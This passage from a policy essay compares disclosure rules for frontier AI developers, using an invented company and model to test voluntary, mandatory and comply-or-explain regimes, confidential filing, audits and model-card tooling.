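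Voluntary fields with outside scoring suit subjects that nobody yet knows how to standardise, such as how companies use their most capable models internally. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from such use, but doesn't specify which facts to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking how long the models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Scorers could try these questions for a year or two before legislators settled on wording.

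### One model under three rules

Larkfield, an invented company with annual revenue of $2 billion, makes a general-purpose model called Heron. Suppose that each rule covers the same six fields, and that Larkfield always reveals as little as it can without lying. Under the mandate, it has to publish an answer for every field, including its five largest data sources. Under comply or explain, it can leave a field blank if it publishes a reason.

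| Field and the facts | Voluntary, with outside scoring | Mandatory minimum | Comply or explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence: customers may not train rival models on Heron's output | Link to the licence | Link to the licence | Link to the licence |
| Intended use: office work, though Larkfield knows that many people ask medical questions | "Everyday productivity" | Office work, and a list of banned uses | Office work, and a list of banned uses |
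| Training data: mostly web pages and a licensed news archive; 1% comes from pirated books | "Public and licensed data", which scores zero | The five largest sources, which don't include the books | "Withheld. A supplier's contract forbids us to name it." |
| Computing power: 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Blank, which scores zero | 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations | "Withheld to protect trade secrets" |
| Dangerous capabilities: without safeguards, Heron beats expert biologists at solving laboratory problems; nobody tested chemistry | A low biology score, measured with safeguards on | The same biology score; chemistry "not tested" | Biology "withheld for security"; chemistry "not tested, because biology is the greater risk" |
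| Energy: Larkfield rents its chips and has no meter readings | Blank, which scores zero | An estimate of about 210,000 MWh | "Unknown. Our cloud provider does not share its readings." |

The choice of rule makes no difference to the licence, which Larkfield would publish anyway. It also makes little difference to intended use, because none of the rules requires Larkfield to report how people actually use Heron. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* does not require this either. It lets a company describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, and neither description would reveal the medical questions.

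For training data, the mandate reveals the most, but it misses the pirated books because they fall below its cutoff. Under comply or explain, Larkfield gives a reason that applies to the news archive but not to the books. A specific question, such as whether the company downloaded any books from pirate sites, would force Larkfield to admit it or lie. Requiring a separate reason for each withheld source would also help.

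Larkfield's low biology score is accurate but misleading, because an attacker might find a way around the safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that addresses this. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, including which safeguards were active and what score would suggest a dangerous ability. Scorers give each criterion one point, half a point or none. To earn the full point for stating what score would suggest a dangerous ability, a developer must also say whether it chose that score before running the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three company reports published before it.

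STREAM replaces vague questions with precise ones to prevent boilerplate. For example, a scorer might ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. A legislature could use such questions in a mandate, but they wouldn't guarantee good testing. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a thorough description of a bad test can earn full marks.

Larkfield's excuse for the missing energy figure is the easiest to reject, because the company can estimate it from the computing power:

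energy = (total operations ÷ operations per chip per second) × power per chip

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training took 7.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 208 million chip-hours. At 1 kW per chip, including cooling, that is about 208,000 MWh. A company can enter "N/A" for energy on the EU form only if it can't make an estimate because a supplier has withheld critical information, and it must then state what is missing. Larkfield's answer would not be allowed under that rule. But rivals can reverse the calculation, so publishing a precise energy figure would reveal computing power even if another rule kept it confidential.

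### A required core and reasons for other blanks

Two rules could be combined so that developers must fill in a short list of core fields and give a reason for any other field they leave blank. SB 53 already requires a core set of facts, in the transparency report that developers must publish with each new frontier model. But developers don't have to explain why they leave out facts the law doesn't list.

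If developers gave the reasons in their own words, many would probably write boilerplate, as British companies have. Fixed reason codes would at least let readers count and compare the reasons.

| Reason code | What a reader learns | What would make it harder to misuse | Closest existing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | The developer has no result | A reason, and a date for any planned test | The EU form's "N/A" for energy |
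| Not applicable | The question doesn't fit the model | One sentence explaining why | The NeurIPS checklist |
| Withheld as a trade secret | The developer has the answer and fears helping rivals | Giving the full answer to a regulator | SB 53's grounds for redaction |
| Withheld for security | The developer has the answer and considers it dangerous | A statement from an outside body that has seen it | STREAM's rule on sensitive details |

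Codes would separate reasons that companies now combine, as OpenAI did when it cited both competition and safety for withholding a whole list of facts about GPT-4. Readers could also see whether other companies had published the same item. If nine companies reported their energy use and a tenth marked it "withheld for security", readers would have reason to question the tenth company's explanation.

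Developers could abuse the codes by picking the most respectable one rather than the true one. Rule makers could limit this by allowing each code only for fields where it makes sense. They might allow "withheld for security" for the details of a biology test but not for the licence. A false "not measured" would still be hard to catch unless an investigator could inspect the developer's records.

STREAM is stricter about security. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms that it has shown them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about them. STREAM also requires reasons in one case. If a developer has no human scores to compare with the model's, it must explain why and offer another comparison.

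### Full answers in confidence

The EU form goes furthest in giving different readers different amounts of detail.

| Item | EU AI Office | National authorities | Businesses that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Computing power | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
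| Energy use | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Intended or restricted uses | Full description | Full description | Full description |

The AI Office could learn that training Heron took 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations, a national authority could learn only that it took roughly 10²⁶, and a customer would learn neither figure. Regulators see the form only on request, so it may never reach anyone in government. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) merely encourages companies to consider publishing the information. Businesses get their version without asking and can request anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits. The developer should normally answer within 14 days.

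California requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar division, with general summaries for the public and sensitive details for regulators or trusted outsiders. Some facts could also become public after a short delay, once they were less useful to rivals. They concede that companies would still face some risk, since a regulator may be alarmed by what it reads. The chance that a regulator will find something alarming is a good reason to require confidential filing, even though it gives companies a reason to dislike it.

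The public has to trust the regulator to read the documents and act on them. A statement like the one STREAM uses makes this easier, because readers at least learn that someone outside the company has seen the withheld result.

### Audits

An auditor doesn't have to check every field to discourage lying. Suppose Larkfield's documents contain 40 answers and an auditor checks ten at random. If one answer is false, the chance of finding it is 10 in 40, or 25%. If four are false, the chance of finding at least one is:

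1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 70%

Random checks are therefore better at catching habitual dishonesty than a single important lie. If the maximum fine is $1 million, as under SB 53, a 25% chance of being caught means an expected fine of at most $250,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train Heron. An auditor could catch important lies more often by always checking the fields that a developer has most reason to falsify, such as dangerous-capability results, and sampling the rest.

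Current and proposed schemes mostly audit a company's safety practices, not a sample of its published answers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that the EU code tells companies to bring in independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. An outsider with good access can find things that no public document would reveal. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the research organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

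The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that all frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to hire an auditor to certify that they follow their own frameworks. Very large ones would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge every six months whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. The verifier's check matters because a developer could fully comply with its own framework even if that framework were weak.

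Each company would choose its own verifier. King expects competition to reward competent verifiers and the threat of losing a licence to deter shoddy work. But a company might prefer a lenient verifier, and the government would have to notice the leniency before it could revoke the licence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal rules and concluded that most of what such a regime needs, including measurement methods and assessors, doesn't exist yet.

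None of this is imminent at the federal level. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### A dozen companies and millions of uploads

Audits and confidential filing are practical for a dozen large companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. That keeps the number of regulated organisations manageable, but only if the thresholds are well chosen. King points out that the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier covers only companies with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would fall outside that tier.

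Only about 3% of the 2.94 million Hugging Face models in Erfan and colleagues' snapshot had more than 100 downloads. Writing cards for the rest, at 40 minutes each, would take about 1.9 million hours, mostly for models that hardly anyone uses.

Checking a sample would be feasible. Spending two hours on each of 1% of the models would occupy about 33 full-time inspectors for a year. Enforcement would be much harder, because an uploader may use a pseudonym and live in another country. The platform could delete models with incomplete cards, but that would remove a lot of harmless work.

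Hugging Face's software could do more than a law here. Suppose a student spends three hours adapting an open model to write recipes, using one chip that draws 0.4 kW.

| Field | What the platform or its software could do | What the student would do |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Copy the original model's licence | Confirm or correct it |
| Intended use | Ask for one sentence | Write it |
| Training-data sources | Link to the original model's card and ask what is new | Link to the recipes |
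| Computing power | Record the chip and the three hours | Nothing |
| Dangerous-capability results | Link to the original model's results and warn that they may no longer apply | Add any new tests |
| Energy use | Calculate 1.2 kWh for the chip | Nothing |

This would take the student about two minutes. Similarly, when people modify a general-purpose model and become legally responsible for the new version, the EU code limits their duties to the modification. The warning in the fifth row matters because further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so copying the original safety results without comment could mislead readers.

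A platform could make some of these fields compulsory. Developers could choose a licence from a required menu in seconds, and the answer would be usable as long as "no licence" was an option. Requiring a paragraph on limitations would mostly produce filler from people who just want to finish the upload. The platform could ask for that paragraph only once a model passed 100 downloads, which would limit the request to roughly 3% of models. Until then, the card could show "not stated by the developer" instead of "More Information Needed", and software could count the field as blank.
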